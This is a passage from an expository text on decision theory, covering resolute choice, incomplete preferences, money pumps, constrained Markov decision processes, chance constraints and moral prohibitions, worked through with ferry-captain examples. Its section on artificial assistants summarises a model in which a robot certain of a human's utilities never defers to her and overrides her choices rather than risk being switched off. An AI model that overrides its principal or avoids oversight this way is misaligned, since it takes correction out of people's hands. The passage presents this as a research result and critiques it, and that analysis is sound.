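One reply, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*, is that she should make the better plan and stick to it, so that she keeps her $5. But when the time comes, she has to take the $2,400 even though she now prefers the gamble, and she needs some reason to follow a plan she would no longer make.

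Another reply is that her valuation need not change. She chose the plan for the guarantee it gave her across all 100 tickets, and she can go on judging her options as parts of that plan after the draw. Critics object, correctly, that tickets 35–100 can no longer affect her. But the claim that she must therefore ignore them is very close to the sure-thing principle, which the argument was supposed to establish. An agent who judges each choice afresh does lose $5, and this gives her a reason to change either her preferences about risk or the way she carries out plans, but it doesn't show which of the two she should change.

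The argument also applies to Ellsberg's urn. An agent who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" might then learn that the ball isn't yellow and be allowed to switch. If she updates every probability in C, her chance of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and her chance of black from 0 to 2/3. By the maxmin rule she switches to red, so she ends up with "red or yellow", the bet she turned down.

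## Several objectives and options that cannot be ranked

The captain's utility of 12 for a fast, calm crossing covers everything she cares about in the crossing, including speed and comfort. When there are many combinations of speed and comfort, it is easier to score each objective separately and then combine the scores. This works only if her preferences have a certain structure. Some agents also can't say how much of one objective they would give up for another.

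### Adding up the objectives

Suppose the captain is choosing a boat for the season and cares about punctuality and comfort. She scores the worst level of each objective 0 and the best 1, and uses lotteries to score the levels in between, as the traveller did with Bangkok.

| Boat | Punctuality | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Catamaran | 1 | 0.2 |
| Steamer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Launch | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The simplest way to combine the scores is the additive form,

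u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂, with k₁ + k₂ = 1,

where u₁ is the punctuality score and u₂ the comfort score. To see what this assumes, compare two coin tosses. One gives her either the best level of both objectives or the worst level of both. The other gives her either the best punctuality with the worst comfort or the worst punctuality with the best comfort. Both tosses offer the same chances on each objective taken alone, and they differ only in which levels occur together. The additive form requires her to be indifferent between them, and between all similar pairs of tosses that use other levels.

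This condition is also sufficient. Let u(x, y) be the utility of punctuality x with comfort y, and let the worst combination, (x₀, y₀), have utility 0. Indifference between the two tosses means that u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y). Since u(x₀, y₀) is 0, u(x, y) is the sum of u(x, y₀), which depends only on punctuality, and u(x₀, y), which depends only on comfort.

Each weight measures the value of going from the worst level of an objective to the best, not the objective's importance in general. If the worst boat ran three hours late instead of one, k₁, the weight on punctuality, would be larger even though the captain cared no more about each minute of delay.

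### When the objectives interact

Many people would not be indifferent between the tosses. If passengers recommend a ferry only when it is both punctual and comfortable, the captain may prefer the toss that gives both or neither. If they complain only when they are both late and seasick, she may prefer the toss that guarantees either punctuality or comfort.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa covered such cases in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) with a weaker condition, mutual utility independence. The captain must rank lotteries over punctuality in the same way whatever the fixed level of comfort, and lotteries over comfort in the same way whatever the fixed level of punctuality. Her utility function then has the form

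u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of the best punctuality with the worst comfort, k₂ is the utility of the worst punctuality with the best comfort, and the two no longer have to add up to 1. With the worst comfort, utility rises from 0 to k₁ as punctuality improves, so it equals k₁u₁. With the best comfort, it rises from k₂ to 1, so it equals k₂ + (1 − k₂)u₁. At any other level of comfort, it lies a fraction u₂ of the way from k₁u₁ to k₂ + (1 − k₂)u₁, which gives the formula. The formula is called multiplicative because 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) when k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂) isn't zero.

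Suppose k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3, so the last coefficient is 0.2. The toss for both or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, and the toss for one or the other has 0.4. The catamaran scores 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.60, and the steamer scores 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.096, or about 0.64. An additive function with weights in the same ratio, 0.625 and 0.375, would give the catamaran 0.70 and the steamer 0.675, so it would rank the wrong boat first. If instead k₁ = 0.7 and k₂ = 0.5, the last coefficient is −0.2. The captain then prefers the toss for one or the other, and the catamaran scores higher, with 0.76 against about 0.72 for the steamer.

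The captain's ranking of the boats can't by itself show whether her objectives interact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so some additive function always ranks the boats in the same order. But that function would rank lotteries over the boats incorrectly, and only her choices among those lotteries could reveal the mistake. If she would gamble on arriving early in a comfortable boat but not in an uncomfortable one, the multiplicative form fails too, and she has to assign a utility directly to each combination of arrival time and comfort.

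### Neither better nor equally good

Both forms assume that the captain knows k₁ and k₂, and so how much comfort would make up for a given delay. Other agents may have no such exchange rate between their objectives. Suppose a student doesn't prefer a career as a clarinettist to one in law, or the reverse. If she thinks the two are equally good, she should prefer a law career that pays an extra $100 a year to the clarinet career, because the extra pay makes law better than before. But she may well remain undecided. If so, she neither ranks one of the original careers above the other nor thinks them equally good, and her preferences violate completeness. This is called the *small-improvement argument*.

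*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes two standard interpretations of this example. Her preferences may be incomplete, so that she has no ranking of the two careers, or they may be indeterminate, so that nothing determines which ranking she has.

She may also have an ordinary utility function but be unable to detect small differences in utility. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model an agent who can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by no more than σ. Suppose σ is 1, the law career is worth 9.5, the clarinet 10 and the improved law career 10.7. The student can tell the two law careers apart but can't tell either from the clarinet.

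If this explanation is right, any improvement worth more than 2σ must end her indecision. If she notices a $100 difference between two law careers, σ is worth less than $100, so a $200 raise should be enough for her to choose. If she is still undecided after a $5,000 raise, either dissimilar careers are much harder for her to compare than similar ones, or she really has no exchange rate.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which rationality conditions such arguments need in order to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the student's preferences are complete. In that case "no preference" can only mean indifference, so her attitudes to the three careers violate transitivity.

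### Requiring every utility or every probability to agree

Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness, unlike the other axioms, is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) reports. He looked for a single utility function u that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent strictly prefers L to M, and gives them equal expected utility whenever she is indifferent. But nobody can recover her preferences from u, because u also ranks pairs that she does not rank.

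Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this loss by using a set U of utility functions. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

They proved that such a set exists if and only if her preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and are continuous, meaning that they are preserved in the limit. They also assume that the prizes form a compact set, which any finite set does. The agent may be a single person with several objectives or a group, such as a ferry company whose partners must all agree.

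Suppose the captain uses the additive form but can only say that her weight on punctuality is between 0.5 and 0.7:

| Boat | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catamaran | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Catamaran refitted to comfort 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Steamer | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Launch | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.675 |

The refitted catamaran scores higher than the ordinary one at every weight, so she prefers it. She ranks neither catamaran against the steamer, so this is a case of small improvement. Using only the weight of 0.6 would give her an Aumann utility, but it would assign the same value to the ordinary catamaran and the steamer.

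The set U isn't quite unique. We can add a constant to any function in it, or include weighted sums of its functions, without changing the preferences it represents. The utility functions for weights 0.5 and 0.7 therefore represent the same preferences as the functions for all weights from 0.5 to 0.7.

Truman Bewley proposed the corresponding theory for beliefs in 1986. The agent has one utility function and a set C of probability functions, and f ≽ g exactly when E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C. If the captain thinks the chance of a storm is between 0.2 and 0.6, she prefers the sheltered route to staying in port, because its expected utility is at least 2.4 and that of staying is 2. She can't rank sailing direct against either, because its expected utility falls from 8.6 to 1.8 as the chance of a storm rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

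An agent may be unsure of both her objectives and her beliefs. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) represents this with a set of utility functions and a set of probability functions. One option is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every pairing of a utility function with a probability function. With two utility functions and three probability functions, for example, there are six pairings to compare.

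### What to choose when nothing is best

Neither representation tells the captain which unranked option to take. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for narrowing the choice:

- Reject an option only if some other option is better on every utility function.
- Keep only options that are best on at least one utility function.

These rules disagree about the launch. It beats the catamaran at a weight of 0.5 and the steamer at 0.7, so no single boat beats it at every weight from 0.5 to 0.7, and the first rule allows it. But it isn't the best boat at any of those weights, so the second rule excludes it. The second rule seems better here, because the captain could have chosen a better boat whatever her exchange rate turned out to be. Both rules still allow the catamaran and the steamer.

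Bewley's theory does not rank sailing direct against taking the sheltered route. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps her current plan unless an alternative is better under every probability in C. Of two captains with the same beliefs and utilities, one who had planned to sail direct would do so, while one who had planned to stay in port would switch to the sheltered route. The maxmin rule ranks the sheltered route best whatever the original plan, but it adds an assumption of pessimism that the unanimity rule does not make.

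### Trading down to a worse boat

Suppose the captain owns the refitted catamaran. A dealer offers her the steamer for it, and then offers her an ordinary catamaran for the steamer. She has no preference between the boats in either exchange, so it seems she may accept both. But then she has swapped a refitted catamaran for an ordinary one, which is worse at every weight she considers. Defenders of completeness conclude that her incomplete preferences are irrational.

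This argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences because the captain doesn't prefer either exchange. She may keep the steamer, so the dealer can't count on making a profit.

If accepting both offers is irrational, one of the two acceptances should be irrational. It is hard to fault her for accepting the ordinary catamaran, since by then the refitted one is gone and she doesn't prefer the steamer. Her mistake is perhaps giving up the refitted catamaran, which exposes her to a loss with no chance of getting anything she prefers to it. A cautious agent would refuse any trade like this.

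However, a dealer can exploit this caution. Suppose he makes the captain four offers in order, and his dealings with her end as soon as she accepts one. She can keep the refitted catamaran and pay $1, keep it and pay $2, swap it for the steamer, or swap it for the steamer and pay $1. If she refuses them all, she keeps it for nothing. Assume that a few dollars never decide between the two boats for her. She can foresee the offers, so she reasons backwards:

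1. At the fourth offer, she might keep the catamaran or pay $1 for the steamer.
2. At the third, caution tells her to take the steamer free. If she goes on, she might pay $1 for it, and she can't get anything she prefers to it.
3. At the second, she is therefore choosing between paying $2 to keep the catamaran and getting the steamer, and might do either.
4. At the first, she pays $1, because going on might cost her $2 and can't bring her anything she prefers.

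She has paid for something she could have kept for free. But she was cautious only because she couldn't predict what she would do at the fourth offer. Suppose she adopts a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has turned down. At the fourth offer she has already turned down a free steamer, so she won't pay for one, and she keeps her catamaran. Knowing this, she has no reason to pay at the start. In the original pair of exchanges, the policy lets her take the steamer but stops her from swapping it for the ordinary catamaran.

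The policy never forces her to take a worse option over a better one. If it excludes an option because she turned down something better, then by transitivity it also excludes everything worse than that option. The policy needs an extra rule for when every remaining option is worse than something she has turned down. She can then ignore what she turned down and take any option that isn't worse than another still available.

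Critics object that past options shouldn't matter. A second captain with the same preferences also owns a steamer, but never owned a refitted catamaran. She may swap her steamer for an ordinary catamaran, while the first captain may not, although they face the same choice and the same future. On this view, the first captain is letting a sunk cost influence her.

The same disagreement arose over resolute choice in the Allais problem. There, the agent planned before the draw to take the $2,400, and sticking to that plan meant taking it even though she preferred the gamble after the draw. Letting history decide is much easier to defend in the captain's case, because she prefers neither boat and so gives up nothing by her own standards. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument isn't a theorem, because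 it depends on substantive assumptions that may be false. One such assumption here is that only the options still open should guide a choice.

The policy makes the captain act as if her preferences were more complete. Once she has given up the refitted catamaran for the steamer, she treats the steamer as better than the ordinary catamaran. But she may still accept or refuse a catamaran refitted to comfort 0.35. If she had thought the steamer and the ordinary catamaran equally good, she would have to accept. Avoiding the loss therefore requires some consistency over time, but not a ranking of every pair.

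### Artificial assistants and forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues argue that artificial agents need to represent incomplete preferences. They study a game in which a robot must learn a human's utility from her choices and maximise it. The robot finds a possible replacement for her current option. It can make the replacement at once, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the replacement or switches the robot off.

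The analysis first assumes that the human has a single utility function. If she sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake and the robot is certain of her utilities, it never defers to her. For example, suppose the robot can replace her current option, worth 8, with one worth 10. If she chooses correctly 90% of the time, deferring is worth 9.8 on average, while making the replacement without asking is worth 10. Uncertainty about her utilities can make deferring worthwhile, because her decision may prevent a mistake by the robot. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

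Incompleteness matters because developers who train language models usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a human with two utility functions settles each forced choice by weighting them, and that the weights vary randomly between choices. If the captain's weight on punctuality averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, she picks the catamaran over the steamer about 85% of the time and the steamer the rest of the time. To the robot, this looks like random error, although she would never pick the ordinary catamaran over the refitted one. A robot that is certain of her utilities will then override her, even though she has made no mistakes.

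They then let the human report that options are incomparable, and have the robot score options on each of her utility functions separately. They prove that deferring to a rational human is now never dominated, meaning no other action is better for her. In a separate example, their method recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such reports.

These results don't establish that safe assistants require incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people have several utility functions, that the robot should maximise human preferences and, for the result about forced choices, that a random weight decides between the utility functions. Their argument that the robot will always override the person applies only to a robot with no uncertainty. A robot that is unsure of the person's utilities may defer to them even after learning from forced choices.

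"Never dominated" is also a weak guarantee. Suppose the captain runs the steamer, the robot proposes the catamaran, and she can't rank them. In the model, she keeps her current boat unless the new one is better, so deferring leaves her with the steamer and acting at once gives her the catamaran. Neither boat is better on both of her utility functions, so acting without her permission isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot takes no action in such cases, but this is a further rule for unranked options that doesn't follow from their theorem.

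## Budgets and risk limits as restrictions on the options

An agent who can't say how much comfort would make up for a delay can still set a limit on one objective and then do as well as possible on the other. This is *constrained maximisation*. The utility function ranks the options, and the constraint determines which of them are in the feasible set. The agent chooses x to

maximise U(x) subject to C(x) ≤ b,

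where C(x) is the cost of x and b is the budget.

### The price of a limit

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method turns the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* is

L(x, λ) = U(x) + λ(b − C(x)),

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. An option that exceeds the budget loses λ for each unit of the excess, and one that stays below it gains λ for each unit left over.

Suppose x litres of fuel bring the captain a utility of 8√x, and she has 16 litres. She burns them all, for a utility of 32. If λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 8√x + 16 − x, which is highest at 16 litres. A captain with unlimited fuel who had to give up 1 unit of utility per litre would therefore burn the same amount. The multiplier also measures the utility gained per litre when the limit is raised slightly. A 17th litre would raise her utility by about 0.98, and for smaller additions the gain per litre gets closer to 1. If she had more fuel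 than she could use, λ would be zero.

A price and a limit lead to the same choice only while circumstances stay the same. If demand doubles, so that x litres are worth 16√x, a captain who pays 1 per litre burns 64 litres, while a captain with a 16-litre tank still burns 16. The price would have to rise to 2 per litre for the first captain to burn only 16 litres.

### When the best policy is a coin toss

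At the right price for fuel, the captain chooses a single amount because each extra litre is worth less than the last. Suppose instead that she has only two ways to make a trip. A fast trip gives a reward of 10, but its wake does one unit of damage to the harbour. A slow trip gives 4 and does no damage. The harbour authority allows an average of 0.5 units of damage per trip. If she goes fast with probability p, her expected reward is 4 + 6p and her expected damage is p. The limit keeps p at or below 0.5, so she does best by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which gives an expected reward of 7.

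Raising the limit by 0.1 would add 0.6 to her expected reward, so the multiplier is 6. But with a penalty of 6 per unit of damage, a fast trip is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as a slow one. The coin toss is then optimal, but so is every other policy, including always going fast, which breaks the limit, and always going slow, which earns 3 units less expected reward than the coin toss. With a penalty of 5.9 she always goes fast, and with 6.1 she always goes slow, so no fixed penalty makes the coin toss her only optimal policy.

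Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but any strategy except the uniform one lets the opponent profit by changing theirs. Similarly, the even mixture has a Lagrangian of 7 for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, while any other policy has a Lagrangian below 7 for some value.

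One solution, used in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), is to update the multiplier as the agent acts and include its current value in the agent's description of its situation. Suppose the captain's multiplier on damage starts at 5.95 and changes after each trip by a fifth of the difference between that trip's damage and 0.5. She goes fast, so the multiplier rises to 6.05, and then she goes slow, so it falls back to 5.95. She keeps alternating between the two speeds, which gives an average reward of 7 and average damage of 0.5.

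A fixed penalty per unit of damage does even worse if the captain can't mix her options. Suppose she has to choose one speed for the whole season, and a medium speed gives a reward of 6 with 0.5 units of damage. Medium is now her best permitted choice. But it beats fast only if the penalty is above 8, and beats slow only if the penalty is below 4, so no penalty makes it optimal. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, gives an example with the same structure and concludes that fixed penalties can't in general replace constraints.

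### Constrained Markov decision processes

The captain's trips are a small example of a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent takes an action, which together with the current state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. "State" here means the agent's current situation, which its actions affect, unlike Savage's states. A policy gives a probability for each action in each state, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

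A *constrained* Markov decision process has several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one of them, subject to a minimum for the expected total of each of the others. Szepesvári, drawing on Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these processes, explains that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may need to randomise. The best policy can also depend on how likely the agent was to start in each state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state.

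Szepesvári's example has a left state and a right state. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward function and −1 under the second. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 under both. Suppose only the first step counts and the expected reward under the second function must be at least zero. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it should always move right from the left state. If it starts on the left three quarters of the time, it should move with probability 1/3, and if it always starts there, it should never move. The best choice in the left state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in the right state, even when it started in the left.

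Randomising also has practical drawbacks. Szepesvári notes that engineers may find it hard to explain or take responsibility for a system that chooses actions at random. But the best policy that doesn't randomise can be much worse than the best one that does, and checking whether any such non-random policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large problems.

A limit that must hold on every run, instead of on average, is easier to handle. If the captain has ten trips and may do five units of damage in total, we can add the remaining allowance to the state and make the reward minus infinity once the allowance goes below zero. This gives an ordinary decision process with more states, in which the captain makes five fast trips and five slow ones and no longer needs to flip a coin. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026)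 attributes a construction of this kind to Sootla and colleagues, but itself uses a bounded penalty.

### Whether every goal is a single reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this fails for some tasks if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and its task is to take a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this. If a reward function makes both ways optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too. The problem disappears if the state includes a record of what the agent did before.

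Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences fit the hypothesis. They start from preferences among lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for an event as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom, by which putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when there is a reward function r such that

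u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

An agent that dislikes variance can violate the extra axiom. Suppose it first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it picks the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. It has to remember the first reward to do this, so the state must include that reward.

Constraints on averages cause a deeper problem because they conflict with the original axioms. Bowling and colleagues assume that a constrained agent prefers any lottery within its limits to any lottery outside them. The captain therefore prefers a slow trip, with a reward of 4, to a fast trip, which breaks the limit. Mixing each option evenly with a slow trip turns the fast trip into the coin toss, which is within the limit and has an average reward of 7, but leaves the slow trip unchanged. She now prefers the coin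 toss to the slow trip, and this reversal violates independence.

Her preferences also violate continuity. She prefers the coin toss to a slow trip and a slow trip to a fast one, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and a fast trip to be exactly as good as a slow trip. No such mixture exists, because adding any chance of a fast trip to the coin toss takes her over the limit. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that lexical priority, in which a second objective counts only when options tie on the first, violates continuity but keeps independence. They prove that, with discounting, agents with lexical priorities never need to randomise and have a policy that is best from every starting point.

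How much this matters for the reward hypothesis depends on whether the limit is part of the captain's own goal. If the harbour authority imposes it, the limit only removes some of the policies she can choose. She still prefers fast trips to slow ones, and her ranking by expected reward satisfies all the axioms. But if she cares about the harbour herself and "no more than 0.5 on average" is part of her goal, no single reward of the kind Sutton described can express that goal. One could argue that she should change it, because she must really care about the amount of damage and so should be willing to trade it for reward at some rate. That may well be true of wake damage, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis covers the goal she has.

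### Capping the chance of ruin

Regulators and investors often limit the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average cost. Suppose a ferry owner maximises expected profit but rejects any option with more than a 1% chance of ruin, a loss of 100. She can take a safe contract that pays 1, or a venture with a 98.5% chance of gaining 10 and a 1.5% chance of ruin. The venture has an expected profit of 8.35, but its chance of ruin exceeds the 1% limit, so she takes the contract.

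Now a coin toss decides whether she gets the option she has chosen or receives 1. Choosing the venture gives her a 0.75% chance of ruin, a 49.25% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 1. The chance of ruin is within the cap and the expected profit is 4.675, so she prefers the venture to the contract, which still pays 1 for certain. By independence, mixing both options with the same third option shouldn't have changed her ranking.

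No utility function for profit can produce both choices. The first requires

u(1) > 0.985u(10) + 0.015u(−100).

The second requires 0.4925u(10) + 0.0075u(−100) + 0.5u(1) > u(1). Subtracting 0.5u(1) from both sides and doubling gives the first inequality reversed.

Giving ruin a very low utility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner assigns ruin a utility of −890 and every other outcome a utility equal to its profit. She then prefers a venture that could gain her 10 to a certain gain of 1 exactly when the risk of ruin is below 1%, as the cap requires. But if the venture could gain her 100, she would accept any risk below 10%. With a utility function, a large enough gain can always compensate for more risk, which the cap is meant to prevent.

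### Paying not to know

The owner's reversal also affects how she values information. Suppose she has chosen the venture, and someone offers to show her the coin before she commits. If it has landed in favor of the venture, her risk of ruin rises to 1.5%, and the cap makes her switch to the contract. Seeing the coin would therefore leave her with 1 however it landed, instead of an expected 4.675, so she should pay up to 3.675 to avoid seeing it.

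Weather forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose a trip has a 0.8% risk of an accident, a safe trip earns 10, an accident costs 100 and staying in port earns nothing. Without a forecast, the captain can sail under a 1% cap, and her expected profit is 0.992 × 10 − 0.008 × 100, or 9.12. On one day in five the forecast is bad and the risk rises to 4%. On the other days it is good and there is no risk. If the cap applies after the forecast, she sails only on good days:

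| | Expected profit without a forecast | Expected profit with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9.12 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 9.12 |
| 1% cap | 9.12 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The forecast is worth nothing to her without the cap, because she would sail anyway, but with the cap she would pay up to 1.12 to avoid hearing it.

An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information that affects only her beliefs. She can ignore a forecast, because every act open to her before it is still open afterwards. Under a cap on the probability of a storm, she can't ignore a forecast that raises the probability above the cap. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, distinguish limits that depend on the state of the world from limits that depend on what the agent believes. A table of consequences can represent a rule against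 sailing in a storm as an infinite loss in that state, but not a rule against sailing when a storm is too probable. In the same state, the second rule may forbid one captain to sail and permit another who has heard less.

Such a rule can also make a captain pay far too much for information. If her risk is 1.1%, she can't sail. Suppose a report is equally likely to change this to 0.9% or 1.3%. The report contains little information, but half the time it lets her sail for an expected profit of 9.01, so it is worth about 4.5 to her. A captain with a risk of 0.9% would pay almost as much to avoid a similar report that might put her over the limit.

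Pozzi and colleagues study owners of buildings and other assets, who must make repairs when the probability of failure exceeds a legal threshold. In one of their examples, an owner just below the threshold would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid an inspection, and up to 35% to avoid one that was almost uninformative. They also describe a real environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

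They propose replacing the threshold with penalties for failure, or with charges proportional to its probability. If fines raised the cost of an accident from 100 to 300, the captain's expected profit would be 7.52 without a forecast. With one, she would choose to stay in port on bad days and her expected profit would be 8, so she would pay up to 0.48 for the forecast. But if a safe trip earned 20, she would sail on bad days despite the fine and take the 4% risk. A regulator using this approach can preserve the captain's incentive to pay for forecasts, but can't guarantee that her risk never exceeds 1%.

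### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, presented this problem as a dilemma for *chance-constrained programming*, which optimises subject to limits on probability. In his example, partial information had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower value. In expected utility theory, neither value can be negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as any other information.

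A ferry company's costs can also rise as its information improves. Suppose one day in ten is busy and needs two boats, each boat costs $1,000 a day, and the company must have at least a 90% chance of carrying everyone each day, given what it knows. With no information, it runs one boat for $1,000. If a forecast identifies half the busy days, the company must run a second boat on those days. The chance that any other day is busy is then about 5.3%, which the rule allows, so it runs one boat on the other days and its average cost is $1,050 a day. If it knows all the busy days in advance, it must run two boats on each of them, and its average cost rises to $1,100 a day.

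The dispute that followed lasted more than a decade. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced the method, responded in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), where they complained that Blau had hinted at wider objections about statistics without developing them. In 1985 R. Jagannathan rewrote the chance-constrained problem with a utility function and showed that information then never has negative value. LaValle (1987) replied that the rewritten problem isn't equivalent to the original, so Blau's example stands. LaValle seems right, because no utility function for profit fits the ferry owner's choices. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares the method with an alternative that puts a cost on correcting a shortfall, and calls chance constraints "seriously deficient" for modelling practical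 decisions.

### Applying the cap to the whole plan

Charnes and Cooper's original paper, *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the method as a way to choose decision rules for a whole sequence of choices. This suggests applying the cap once, in advance, to the captain's entire plan. The plan "sail whatever the forecast" has an accident risk of 0.8%, so it is within the cap and earns 9.12. The forecast is then worth nothing instead of −1.12. In general, free information can't have a negative value under this approach, because a plan that ignores it is always available and has the same risk as before. The ferry company can likewise run one boat every day, even if it knows which days will be busy.

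The difficulty comes on a day with a bad forecast, when the plan requires the captain to sail with a 4% risk, four times the cap. The plan allows this because she would have faced no risk if the forecast had been good, but her passengers that day do not benefit from the good forecast they might have had. If she reconsiders and applies the cap to the rest of the day, she stays in port. To follow the plan, she needs to be resolute, as McClennen recommended in the Allais problem, but here she may have to defend her resolve to the people on board.

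The cap on a plan may also require her to choose at random. If a bad forecast raised the risk to 6%, always sailing would have a risk of 1.2%. The best plan within the cap is to sail on every good forecast and on five out of six bad ones, chosen at random, so nothing about the weather distinguishes the bad days on which she sails from the others.

Whoever sets a risk cap must also decide how long a period the plan covers. A hundred independent trips with a 0.8% risk each have about a 55% chance of at least one accident, so a captain who meets a 1% cap every day would exceed the same cap applied to the season. If the purpose is to protect each day's passengers, the cap should apply to the risk after the forecast, and the regulator should require the captain to listen to the forecast. If the purpose is to limit an insurer's losses over a year, it makes more sense to cap the risk of the whole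 plan at a level set for a year of trips.

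## Prohibitions written into the utility function

A captain who obeys a 1% cap still accepts some risk of killing people. Many moral rules seem to permit none. "Never kill an innocent person" doesn't specify how much risk is too much, and no profit is supposed to outweigh it. A harbour authority can enforce such a rule by removing acts from the captain's options. But if the rule is her own, it ought to appear in her ranking.

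### Putting the act into the consequence

Suppose a boat is about to run down five swimmers, and the captain of a second boat can stop it only by running over and killing a sixth. If only the number of deaths matters, she should do so. To represent a rule against killing, we can make the description of each consequence include who did the killing. Let each death have a utility of −1 and each killing by the captain a further −100. Running over the sixth swimmer then has a utility of −101 and holding back has a utility of −5, so she should hold back.

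Philosophers call this strategy *consequentialising*. Its defenders claim that every plausible moral theory can be written as a ranking of outcomes plus an instruction to bring about the best one available. The ranking has to be agent-relative, since the other helmsman's ranking gives the extra −100 to his killings, not hers. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* uses agent-relative reasons in this way to explain why people shouldn't break a duty in order to stop others from breaking it more often.

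The captain's own killings are harder to handle. Suppose she has cut a barge loose, and it will run down five swimmers unless she steers it over a sixth. If she does nothing now, she will have killed five people, for a score of −505, while steering over the sixth still scores −101. Her utility function therefore ranks steering over the sixth higher, but a strict ban forbids it however many of her own killings it would prevent. We can get the right answer here by applying the extra −100 only to killings she commits through her present action. But then her utility function changes over time. In the morning, a killing that she will commit in the afternoon counts only as a death, so she hopes that she will run over one swimmer to save five. In the afternoon, she refuses to do it. Removing killings from the menu avoids this inconsistency because that rule restricts only what she can do at the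 time, not what she hopes for.

Lazar accepts that any moral theory can supply a ranking of outcomes but denies that choosing the top-ranked outcome always gives the theory's verdicts. He describes three choices involving runaway trolleys. You may divert a trolley from ten people towards two. If one trolley threatens ten people and another threatens your son, and you can stop only one, you may save your son. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. If an act is permissible only when no alternative is better, the first two verdicts imply that saving ten matters at least as much as not killing two, and that saving your son matters at least as much as saving ten. It follows that you may kill two to save your son, which contradicts the third verdict.

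Lazar's solution gives reasons two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but it can't require you to let your son die. The duty not to kill two people can require you to let him die. A defender of a single ranking could instead describe the son's rescue differently in each case, but this risks making the theory compatible with any verdict.

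### Finite and infinite penalties

In these examples, it is certain who will die. Suppose instead that a short cut past a bathing beach brings the captain a gain of 1 but has probability p of killing a swimmer, and that a killing has a utility of −1000. The short cut's expected utility is then 1 − 1000p, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 1000. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, but a large enough gain would still outweigh the penalty, as it did when the ferry owner gave ruin a very low utility.

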